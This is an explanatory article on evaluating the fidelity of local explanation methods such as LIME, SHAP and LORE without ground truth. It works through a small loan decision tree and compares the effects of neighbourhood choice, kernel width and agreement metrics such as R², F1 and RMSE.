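# Measuring the fidelity of local explanations when no true explanation is available

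## What is being measured, and an example to measure it on

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why it scored one loan application at 0.1, rather than how it scores applications in general. The explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches the model. Fidelity matters when people act on the explanation. In the United States, for example, a lender who turns down an applicant must send a notice stating the "principal reasons", which must reflect the actual basis of the decision. Lenders have brought machine learning into these decisions, and researchers have proposed explanation methods for generating the notices (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A notice is inadequate if it lists sensible reasons that the model didn't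 use.

The difficulty arises when the model is a black box, meaning that people can query its outputs but cannot tell how it computes them. Some models are black boxes because their owners keep them secret. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) give the example of COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending whose workings are a trade secret. More often, the model is simply too large to follow. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that an analyst may know the architecture and every coefficient of a deep neural network and still not know how it arrived at a given prediction. A model is transparent if a person can directly follow its computation for a single input. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds researchers generally recognise as interpretable,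 though a very deep tree can be hard to follow.

Many local explanations are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its influence on the output. Others state a rule. Some methods derive their explanation from a surrogate, a simple model that they fit to imitate the black box, usually only near the input in question.

### The loan tree

Suppose a lender scores applications with a small decision tree. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, where each result determines the next test, until the input reaches an endpoint (a leaf) that holds the output. Every application has four yes/no features: high income, low debt, long employment and homeowner. The tree tests income first, and the lender approves any score of 0.5 or more.

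| Income | Next test | Result of that test | Approval score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Debt | High debt | 0.1 | Decline |
| Low | Debt | Low debt | 0.4 | Decline |
| High | Employment | Short | 0.6 | Approve |
| High | Employment | Long | 0.9 | Approve |

The tree never tests homeownership. The applicant whose result needs explaining has low income, high debt, long employment and no home, and scores 0.1.

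Changing only the applicant's debt to low would raise the score to 0.4, which is still a refusal. Changing only income to high would raise it to 0.9, because the long employment would then count. Changing only employment or only homeownership would not affect the score. Employment is the awkward feature of the four because the tree uses it for other applicants but not for this one. An explanation of the whole tree has to include employment, but there is much less reason to include it in an explanation of this refusal.

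A person can understand a tree this small without software, which makes it useful for testing. An evaluator can run an explanation method on it as if it were a black box, then check the explanation against the tree itself.

### How LIME and SHAP produce an explanation

Two methods will come up again and again. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs nothing from the model except answers to queries, and it works in four steps:

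1. Sample around the input. LIME makes many altered copies of it. For a text it deletes random words; for the loan applicant it would change some of the four answers.
2. Query the model. LIME runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. Weight by closeness. Copies that resemble the original count for more in what follows.
4. Fit a sparse linear model. LIME looks for a weighted sum of a few features that reproduces the recorded outputs as well as it can. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

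In symbols, let $f$ be the black box, $x$ the input to explain, and $G$ the family of simple models under consideration. LIME returns

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is that copy in a simplified, readable form, typically a row with a one for each part that matches the original and a zero for each part that doesn't. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any linear model with more than $K$ non-zero weights. Solving that problem exactly is intractable, so they first select $K$ features with the Lasso, a regression technique that pushes most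 weights to zero, and then fit their weights by least squares.

The downloadable version of LIME for tabular data differs in some details, and Garreau and von Luxburg analysed mathematically how it handles numerical features. By default, it divides each feature into four ranges. To make a sample, it picks a range at random for every feature and draws a value from within it. The closeness weight depends only on how many features have left their original range. They proved that, with many samples and no feature selection, a feature the model never uses gets a weight of zero apart from sampling noise, so homeowner should get a weight near zero for the loan applicant. For a linear model, the weights are proportional to the model's own coefficients. They also found artefacts that can mislead a reader when the model divides the input space into boxes, as decision trees do, so the loan tree isn't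 an especially easy case for LIME even though it is small.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a player's fair share of what a team has earned together. Features take the place of players, and the model's output takes the place of the earnings. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set $S$. The attribution for feature $i$ is

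$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ becomes known in addition to those in $S$. The fraction in front averages that change over every order in which the features could become known, 24 for the loan applicant. The average score over all applicants plus the four attributions equals exactly 0.1, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that among additive attributions, only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other conditions, that missing features get zero and that a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model leaves that feature's contribution the same or larger. LIME's attributions are also additive, but its usual closeness weights violate local accuracy or the condition on changed models, or both. The same paper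 derives different weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values.

### Why nobody can look up the true explanation

An evaluator who has the loan tree can compare an explanation with the tests the tree ran. A black box provides no such readable record. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, attributes the lack of a ground truth to this problem, because having one would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning.

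Human judgment can't replace the missing true explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not have needed the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to score against.

Even when the model is completely open, whoever computes an attribution has to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown, and there is more than one reasonable answer. In the loan tree, suppose that half of all applicants have high debt but that four in five low-income applicants do. If we know only that income is low, filling in debt from the whole population gives an expected score of 0.25, the average of 0.1 and 0.4. Filling it in from low-income applicants gives 0.16. Both numbers are legitimate readings of $v(S)$, and they lead to different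 Shapley values for the same applicant and the same tree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two readings agree in general only if the features are independent. They conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on which mathematical conditions one would like an attribution to satisfy. The disagreement isn't small in practice. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order.

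So reading the loan tree shows which features it tested for this applicant, but not how many points of the score to attribute to each.

The fidelity measures used to judge explanations have the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues compared three published measures. The first tests whether the attributions predict how much the output changes when the input changes, the second whether the named features alone are enough to maintain the model's score, and the third whether the model's score drops when those features are removed. They showed that any two of these measures can rank a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They argue that requiring an explanation to "accurately reflect the model's behaviour" leaves three things open: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. The loan example suggests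 they are right. If so, a fidelity score means little until the evaluator has said which claim it tests.

Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, give another reason why a common ground truth is rare: people want different kinds of explanation. The engineers of a self-driving car may prefer an elaborate explanation and its driver a short one. This makes it hard to rank explanations by usefulness, but it doesn't affect their fidelity, because the driver's preference doesn't change what the model computed.

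### External and internal fidelity

*Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of fidelity, using terms from *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values* (Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris, 2019). External fidelity is how well the predictions an explanation implies match the model's predictions. Internal fidelity is how well the reasons an explanation gives match the computation the model performed.

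External fidelity is the easier of the two to measure because it requires only queries to the black box. Guidotti and colleagues describe the calculation as ordinary accuracy, except that the evaluator scores the simple model against the black box's outputs instead of the real outcomes. The explanation must imply a prediction, as a surrogate or a rule does, so the measure can't be applied to a bare list of important features.

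External fidelity would imply internal fidelity under an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This assumption can easily fail for the loan tree. Suppose every high-income applicant in the lender's files owns a home and no low-income applicant does. A surrogate that approves homeowners and declines everyone else would match every decision on file, but it would give home ownership as the reason, and the tree never tests that feature.

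More data would expose that surrogate, but it would not help with a subtler case. Someone could rebuild the loan tree to test employment first, then income, then debt where income is low, and arrange the leaves so that all sixteen possible applicants get the same scores as before. Unlike the original, the rebuilt tree tests employment for our applicant. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so apart from sampling noise it gives both trees the same explanation. No single list of features can exactly match the tests in both trees, so even perfect external fidelity on every possible input doesn't establish internal fidelity.

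Researchers have put far more work into the external kind, at least for surrogates. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, 34 publications propose a measure of how well a surrogate's outputs match the black box's, and 3 propose a measure of whether the two arrive at their outputs in a similar way. Another 12 check explanations against a transparent model. Messalas and colleagues proposed a score, Top j Similarity, for how alike two explanations made from Shapley values are. An evaluator can use it to compare a surrogate with the black box it imitates, but must then assume that the Shapley values describe both fairly.

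### Accuracy and plausibility are separate questions

Neither kind of fidelity depends on whether the model is right. Accuracy compares predictions with real outcomes, here whether borrowers repay. The loan tree might predict repayment badly, and an explanation that names income and debt would still describe the tree faithfully. An accurate model can also have an explanation that looks absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction was based on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd because the classifier had learned to rely on such words.

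This is also why an evaluator can't go by how convincing an explanation looks, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that a person who sees a strange explanation can't reliably tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong. A loan officer might accept "does not own a home" as a reason for refusal, even though it would be false for this tree. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction about reoffending.

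Checking whether people make better decisions when they see the explanations doesn't measure fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its answers.

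### Three measurements for one applicant

This report applies three measurements to the refused applicant's case. The first fits a surrogate around the applicant and checks whether its predictions match the tree's, both for this applicant and for a set of similar ones. Choosing that set is a separate problem. The second uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, to measure how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It tests external fidelity if the lists are outputs, and comes closer to testing internal fidelity if they are feature weights. The third takes the features the tree tested to reach 0.1, income and debt, and counts how many of them the explanation names and how many other features it names. Ribeiro and colleagues used a similar check on LIME when they introduced the method. This third measurement is the most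 direct test of internal fidelity, but it works only because we can inspect the tree.

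## Choosing the inputs on which to compare

A surrogate can agree with a black box on some inputs and disagree on others, so an agreement score means little unless the evaluator says which inputs it covers. To define this set, called the neighbourhood, the evaluator decides whether to use real or synthetic records, how far they may lie from the explained input, how much weight each one gets, how many to use, and whether to reuse the samples that trained the surrogate. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) distinguishes between the fitting distribution, from which an explanation method draws its training samples, and the evaluation distribution, on which an evaluator scores the result. The evaluation distribution can, and often should, differ from the fitting distribution.

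### Real records or synthetic ones

Take again the surrogate that relies on homeownership alone, for a lender whose high-income applicants all own homes and whose low-income applicants never do. Suppose its formula is

$$g(x)=0.25+0.5\times\text{homeowner}.$$

It gives 0.25 to anyone without a home and 0.75 to anyone with one. Assume that the tree's four leaves are equally common.

| Applicant | Tree's score | Surrogate, if homeownership matches income | Surrogate, if it doesn't |
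|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| High income, short employment | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| High income, long employment | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

On the real records, the surrogate matches every label. Each of its scores is off by 0.15, so the mean squared error is 0.0225, and the variance of the tree's scores is 0.085. R² is therefore 1 − 0.0225/0.085, or 0.74, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average score.

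If a coin flip decides homeownership instead, half the inputs move to the last column, where the surrogate gets every label wrong. Although neither the tree nor the surrogate has changed, label agreement falls to 50%, the mean squared error rises to 0.1475, and R² drops to −0.74, which is worse than answering 0.5 for everyone.

Independent sampling creates inputs that never occur, so the second score isn't necessarily the correct one, even though the tree never tests homeownership. Here it produced low-income homeowners, and with other features the results can be absurd. Burger took five numerical features from US census records, added independent Gaussian noise, and found that 72.9% of the resulting people broke a physical constraint, mostly by having a negative capital gain or capital loss. For someone with zero for both, symmetric noise makes at least one of them negative three times out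 of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. Drawing from the 150 nearest real records produced no violations.

Other synthetic inputs are possible but very unusual. In a breast cancer dataset, the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Burger found that 66% of radius and perimeter pairs were unusual by the standard of the real data when the two values were sampled independently, compared with 12% when the noise preserved their correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both methods gave about 7%.

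The difference between impossible and merely unusual inputs helps to settle which homeowner score to believe. An evaluator has little reason to include impossible inputs, such as people with negative capital gains. But a low-income homeowner could exist, even though there are none in the files. If the lender's notice lists "does not own a home", the applicant will reasonably take it to mean that owning one would have helped. The evaluator can test that by querying the tree on the same applicant with a home added. The tree's score is still 0.1, which the evaluator could not have learned from any real record. But if the surrogate is used only to forecast decisions about people like those on file, 0.74 is the relevant figure.

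The case against testing on the invented homeowner is stronger when the black box is a neural network. The network's output on a combination of features absent from the training data may be close to arbitrary, so a low agreement score could reflect behaviour that no applicant will ever encounter. Burger concludes that no single neighbourhood suits every purpose. When enough queries are feasible, the evaluator can compute the score both with and without such combinations. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the surrogate relies on a correlation in the data.

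### How far from the explained input

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a measure that makes distance explicit. They draw a ball $V_x$ of fixed radius around the explained input $x$, sample points uniformly inside it, and compare the black box $f$ with the surrogate $g$ there:

$$\text{LocalFid}(x,g)=\underset{z\in V_x}{\text{Acc}}\bigl(f(z),g(z)\bigr).$$

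Acc can be any measure of accuracy. They used AUC, which is 1 if the surrogate ranks every input of one class above every input of the other and 0.5 if its ranking is no better than chance. They expressed the radius as a percentage of the distance from $x$ to the farthest record in the dataset. The ball isn't used to fit the surrogate, so an evaluator can vary the radius and see how the score changes.

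They tried this on the half-moons dataset, in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents on a plane. The boundary between the classes curves, so its direction varies from place to place. They trained a random forest (a black box that averages many decision trees) and ran LIME on three points in different places. The three lines LIME fitted had similar slopes, roughly following the boundary's overall direction rather than its direction near each point. Local fidelity was much worse at small radii than at large ones.

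Laugel and colleagues blame LIME's sampling. LIME draws samples from the whole input space and weights nearby ones more heavily, but the weighting evidently didn't make the surrogate local enough. As a result, features that influence predictions everywhere can mask those that matter only locally. In the loan tree, income affects every applicant but debt affects only those with low incomes, so a surrogate that mostly reflects the whole population could understate the effect of debt for our applicant.

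Burger found the same pattern with a neural network on half-moons data. For each of 50 points near the boundary, he fitted a logistic surrogate on 3,000 samples and scored it on 4,500 new ones. The last column below gives the average reduction in squared error relative to a surrogate that always outputs the same probability.

| Distance from the explained input | Share of samples | Mean squared disagreement | Reduction against a constant |
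|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 26% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 58% |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 79% |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 74% |

The overall figure is just an average of the regional errors, weighted by how many samples fall in each region:

$$D=\sum_k \mu(A_k)\,D_k,$$

where $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of samples in region $A_k$ and $D_k$ is the error there. The region nearest the explained input had the largest error and the fewest samples, so it barely affected the total. Burger deliberately chose points where the network was almost undecided, and the contrast may be milder elsewhere. Still, anyone who saw only the overall figure would think the surrogate about twice as accurate near the explained input as it was.

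A smaller radius is the obvious remedy, but the radius can be too small. If our applicant's neighbourhood contains nobody with a high income, the tree declines everyone in it. A surrogate that declines all applicants would then match every label without using any feature. AUC can't be calculated, because it needs inputs from both classes. Laugel and colleagues mention that a neighbourhood can miss the decision boundary, but leave the problem for later work.

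### Kernel width and weights

Instead of cutting off at a radius, an evaluator can keep every sample and give distant ones less weight, as LIME does when it fits its surrogate. The choice of $\sigma$, the kernel width in LIME's weighting formula, can move a score a long way on its own. Suppose each answer that differs from our applicant's multiplies an input's weight by $w$. Over all sixteen possible applicants, the homeowner surrogate's weighted label agreement is

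$$\frac{1+w^2}{(1+w)^2}.$$

Without weighting ($w=1$) this is 50%. It is 56% at $w=0.5$ and 83% at $w=0.1$, and it approaches 100% as $w$ goes to zero. It rises because the surrogate is right about this applicant and a narrow enough kernel gives the other inputs almost no weight.

A narrow kernel can also make the fit fail. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data. When they reduced LIME's kernel width $\sigma$ from 0.75 to 0.1, every coefficient became zero. They traced this to LIME generating samples without regard to $\sigma$ and weighting them afterwards. When $\sigma$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the explained input, and a linear model fitted to what is effectively a single point can only return a constant. An evaluator can detect this with the standard effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$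 is the weight of sample $i$. If 5,000 weighted samples have an effective size of 3, the score depends on about three inputs.

Their alternative, S-LIME, draws its samples at distances comparable to $\sigma$ and weights them equally. If the black box is smooth, the explanation's coefficients approach its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, as $\sigma$ shrinks. For a small neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the best average R² was 0.79 with S-LIME and 0.31 with LIME. But the output of a tree or random forest is constant except at sudden steps, so its gradient is usually zero, and the coefficients of a very local S-LIME explanation are usually zero too. For a decision tree trained on the same data, S-LIME scored 0.34 and LIME 0.36.

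No single width works for every input. For three inputs to the same deep network, Gaudel and colleagues got the highest R² at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. They suggest using R² to choose the width, and they have some evidence that this works. On models whose important features they could read directly from the model, explanations covered those features best at about the widths where R² peaked.

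Choosing the kernel width only by the error at the explained input is riskier. In 2024, *MASALA*, by Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, tested LIME on a network that predicts air temperature at Heathrow Airport. At a kernel width of 0.1, the surrogate fitted such a tiny region that its average error at the explained input was 0.00. But the feature weights varied so much across ten repeats of each explanation that consistency was only 0.54, where 1 means identical explanations. At a width of 1.0, consistency rose to 0.94 and the error to 4.66. The paper's own method avoids a fixed kernel width by grouping real records among which the model behaves roughly linearly. It gave identical explanations every time, with an average error of 0.50.

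### Sampling both sides of the boundary

For a classifier, the neighbourhood should usually contain inputs with both labels. Laugel and colleagues achieve this by expanding a sphere around the explained input until it reaches an input with the other label, then drawing the surrogate's training samples around that point instead. On a dataset of credit card defaults, average local fidelity within a radius of 5% was 0.67 for LIME, 0.70 for LIME with a narrower kernel and 0.85 for the new method. The new method also did best on the other three real datasets, where narrowing the kernel made little difference. They always measured fidelity in a ball centred on the explained input, so the new method wasn't scored on its own training region.

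Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, built the balance into the sampling itself. Their method, LORE, generates 1,000 synthetic neighbours, half of them by searching for inputs with the same label as $x$ and half by searching for inputs with the other label. Each search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with identical copies of $x$ and runs for ten generations, in which it keeps the fittest candidates, swaps feature values between pairs and replaces some values at random. For neighbours with the same label, the fitness of a candidate $z$ is

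$$\mathbb{1}[f(z)=f(x)]+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-\mathbb{1}[z=x],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. The formula rewards the right label and closeness to $x$, and the last term discourages exact copies. The second search replaces $f(z)=f(x)$ with $f(z)\neq f(x)$. LORE then fits a decision tree to the neighbours and reads its explanation from that tree as a rule, plus further rules describing the smallest changes that would reverse the decision.

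The choice of $d$ made little difference. On the German credit data, which classifies 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, the surrogate tree gave the explained person the same label as the black box in 93.8% of cases when LORE used cosine distance, and in 96.6% when it used normalised Euclidean distance. Guidotti and colleagues didn't consider this gap of about 6 people in 200 important, and they suggest that the tree smooths over small differences in the sample. LORE uses cosine distance here only to pick the neighbours, so the 93.8% isn't evidence of how well cosine similarity measures fidelity.

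The researchers also compared LORE's neighbours with simpler choices, averaging over three datasets and several black boxes. With the 100 nearest real records, the surrogate matched the black box's label for the explained input 92.4% of the time, against 96.2% with LORE's neighbours. Random neighbours did slightly better than LORE's, at 96.8%, once the researchers balanced the two labels by oversampling. So for this score, balancing the labels may matter more than the genetic search. LORE was better at predicting which changes would reverse a decision, at 59% against 49%.

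### How many samples, and whether to reuse them

More training samples can improve the surrogate, and more evaluation samples make its score more precise, but neither will correct a badly chosen neighbourhood. In LORE's case, a larger neighbourhood raised the rate of matching labels, though 1,000 samples seemed a reasonable compromise with running time. If the true label agreement is 90%, the score's standard error is about 4 percentage points with 50 independent evaluation inputs and about 1 point with 1,000. Generating more synthetic samples only requires more queries to the model, so precision is seldom a problem unless the region of interest is small. In Burger's experiment, only about 190 of 4,500 samples fell within 0.3 of each explained input.

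Whether to draw new samples for the evaluation matters more, because a surrogate's score on its own training samples partly reflects how well it memorised them. Papers often report that score anyway. *Local Rule-Based Explanations* defines one of its fidelity measures on the instances used to train the surrogate. LORE scores 0.993 on this measure, against 0.855 when the nearest real records are used instead, but the trees being compared were scored on different sets of inputs. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains models of energy systems, measures LIME's fidelity by its R² on the perturbed neighbourhood samples, 5,000 by default. This probably inflates the score very little when the surrogate is linear and has only a few coefficients, because such a model, unlike a large tree, can't memorise 5,000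 points.

*Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, June 2026) compares three kinds of surrogate for explaining four classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. The study drew LIME's perturbations from five distributions (beta, gamma, Gaussian, Pareto and Weibull), with 5,000 samples per explanation and 30 repetitions. Decision-tree surrogates reached an R² of about 1.0 under beta, gamma and Gaussian sampling for all four classifiers, while the usual linear surrogate fell as low as 0.047, for a boosted-tree classifier under Gaussian sampling. These results are hard to interpret. The study describes no separate evaluation samples, and a regression tree without a size limit can reproduce its training data almost exactly, so the trees' high R² may reflect memorization, although trees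 may well suit these classifiers better. Each R² was also measured on samples from the distribution being tested, so a higher value under one distribution may only mean that its samples were easier to fit. The explanations covered only three network records.

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) show more clearly what a more flexible surrogate adds. Their method, HF-LIME, uses multivariate adaptive regression splines to build a surrogate from straight segments that join at chosen feature values. It draws samples directly from a ball around the explained input, with distances that follow the kernel, so it needs no weights. They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball but fits a linear surrogate, across five datasets, three classifiers and six kernel widths. For each, they generated 50,000 samples in the ball and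 calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the black box's.

HF-LIME's RMSE was on average 32% lower than LEMON's and 65% lower than LIME's. LEMON's was 47% lower than LIME's. Since LEMON is linear, like LIME, most of the improvement over LIME seems to come from where the samples lie, and the rest from HF-LIME's bends. LIME's RMSE is also higher partly because, unlike LEMON and HF-LIME, it doesn't train on the kind of sample that the test uses.

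The neighbourhood affected the scores at least as much as the method did. For a neural network on the wine data, HF-LIME's RMSE was 0.008 at a kernel width of 0.1 and 0.202 at LIME's default width, about 25 times as large. A black box's output varies less in a smaller region, so even a poor surrogate's errors tend to be smaller there. RMSEs from different neighbourhoods therefore can't be compared. Shrestha and colleagues also didn't check whether their synthetic inputs were plausible, and a ball extends in every direction, including towards combinations of features that never occur.

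### When different neighbourhoods give different reasons

The choice of neighbourhood can change an explanation without changing its agreement score. Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest on the census data by fitting a linear surrogate to real records near each one. He then shuffled the values of each feature among those records, which broke the correlations between features, and fitted the surrogate again. The most important feature changed in 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he instead drew a second sample from the same records. But the error on the 50 nearest unused real records rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066, so agreement alone gave no reason to prefer either explanation.

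Explanations of different inputs can also contradict each other. Suppose one neighbourhood contains only low-income applicants and yields the rule "high debt, so decline", while another contains only high-income applicants and yields "long employment, so approve". Each rule is always right within its own neighbourhood. Our applicant has high debt and long employment, so both rules apply, and they give opposite answers.

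Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, measure such conflicts. They count two rules as contradictory if they predict different classes and at least 1% of an input's nearest neighbours covered by either rule are covered by both. Their contradiction score also accounts for the amount of overlap, the number of shared features and the rules' confidence. To reduce a conflict, they add one condition to a rule that is too general, while ensuring that it still covers the input it was meant to explain. Across six datasets and 1,350 settings, this lowered the contradiction score by an average of 10.6%, while the rules' F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose by 0.12%.

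Bobek and Mozolewski call that F1 score predictive fidelity, but they calculate it against the true labels, not the black box's outputs. It shows that the narrower rules classify the data about as well as before, but not whether they imitate the model equally well. Their broader point, which doesn't depend on the score, is that readers usually see a local rule without any mention of the neighbourhood in which it holds, and may then apply it everywhere. In the loan example, the rule "long employment, so approve" is harmless only if it includes the condition "among high-income applicants".

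## Measuring whether surrogate and model predict the same

After choosing a neighbourhood, an evaluator runs the black box and the surrogate on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Several metrics can measure how closely the outputs match, and the same surrogate can score very well on one and very poorly on another.

The loan tree is small enough to check every possible applicant. Give each feature the value 1 for high income, low debt, long employment or owning a home, and 0 otherwise. The linear model that best fits the tree's scores over all sixteen combinations, with equal weights, is

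$$g(x)=0.1+0.5\times\text{income}+0.15\times\text{debt}+0.15\times\text{employment}.$$

Homeownership gets a weight of exactly zero. Our applicant, with low income, high debt and long employment, scores 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 on this surrogate and 0.1 on the tree.

### Six measures of agreement

Below, $f$ and $g$ are the scores from the black box and the surrogate, $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ are the corresponding labels, $x$ is the input being explained, and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the inputs in the neighbourhood.

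| Measure | Formula | Range | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | $\mathbb{1}[\hat f(x)=\hat g(x)]$ | 0 or 1 | Checks the label of the explained input |
| Label agreement | $\frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat f(z_i)=\hat g(z_i)]$ | 0 to 1 | Works when the black box returns only labels |
| F1 | $\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$ | 0 to 1 | Focuses on one label, usually the rarer one |
| RMSE | $\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i (f(z_i)-g(z_i))^2}$ | 0 upwards | Gives the typical error in the output's own units |
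| R² | $1-\frac{\sum_i (f(z_i)-g(z_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(z_i)-\bar f)^2}$ | −∞ to 1 | Compares the error with how much the output varies |
| Local concordance | $\max(0,\,1-\lvert f(x)-g(x)\rvert)$ | 0 to 1 | Gives the size of the error at the explained input |

In the F1 formula, $TP$ counts the inputs that both models approve, $FP$ those that only the surrogate approves, and $FN$ those that only the black box approves. The formula leaves out inputs that both decline. In the R² formula, $\bar f$ is the black box's average score in the neighbourhood.

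We now compare the fitted surrogate with three worse ones over all sixteen applicants: the earlier homeowner surrogate, one that gives 0.49 to applicants with a low income and 0.51 to those with a high income, and one that gives everyone 0.1.

| Surrogate | Hit | Label agreement | F1 | R² | RMSE | Local concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear model | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.106 | 0.85 |
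| 0.49 or 0.51 by income | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.283 | 0.61 |
| Homeowner surrogate | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | −0.74 | 0.384 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 for everyone | 1 | 50% | 0.00 | −1.88 | 0.495 | 1.00 |

All four score a hit, including the one that uses no features. With two possible labels, random guessing would score a hit half the time. A miss is more informative, because a surrogate that predicts approval for our applicant can't explain the tree's refusal. Local concordance has the same weakness. It is perfect for the model that gives everyone 0.1, because 0.1 happens to be this applicant's score.

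Label agreement and F1 don't depend on the size of the errors. The second surrogate gets every label right even though its scores barely move. Burger makes the same point with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, which both become the label 1. Conversely, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a complete disagreement because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An evaluator who can query scores should therefore compare them, and also report label agreement if people will act on the labels.

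Averages over the neighbourhood can also hide the surrogate's error for the applicant being explained. The fitted surrogate is exactly right for eight of the sixteen applicants and off by 0.15 for the other eight, including ours, so no applicant's error equals the RMSE of 0.106. The surrogate adds 0.15 for long employment at any income, but the tree uses employment only when income is high. The R² of 0.87 doesn't show that the surrogate is wrong about employment, the feature that makes this applicant an awkward case.

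One remedy is to weight the average towards the explained input. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) uses weighted versions of R², squared error and absolute error for this. Suppose, as before, that each answer that differs from our applicant's multiplies an input's weight by $w$. Keeping the surrogate fixed, its weighted RMSE is

$$0.15\,\frac{\sqrt{1+w^2}}{1+w},$$

which rises from 0.106 at $w=1$ to 0.137 at $w=0.1$, while the weighted R² falls from 0.87 to 0.65. It's simpler to report the error at the explained input separately.

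The same SMILE work extends these measures to models that write text, where there is no score to compare. It measures the distance between the model's responses to the original and altered prompts, and compares it with the distance the surrogate predicts.

### Rare labels and easy baselines

Label agreement can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. Suppose a neighbourhood contains 95 applicants whom the tree declines and 5 whom it approves. A surrogate that declines everyone has 95% label agreement. Its F1 score is 0 if approval is the positive label but 0.97 if refusal is, so the score means little unless the evaluator states which label is positive. A simple fix is to compute fidelity separately for each class, a method by Moradi and Samwald listed in the online catalogue of explanation measures kept by DFKI, a German AI research centre. In this example, fidelity is 100% for the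 declined applicants and 0% for the approved ones.

R² already uses the average score as its baseline. It differs from squared correlation, which ignores the scale of the surrogate's scores and any constant offset. The surrogate that gives 0.49 or 0.51 has a squared correlation of 0.74 with the tree but an R² of 0.06.

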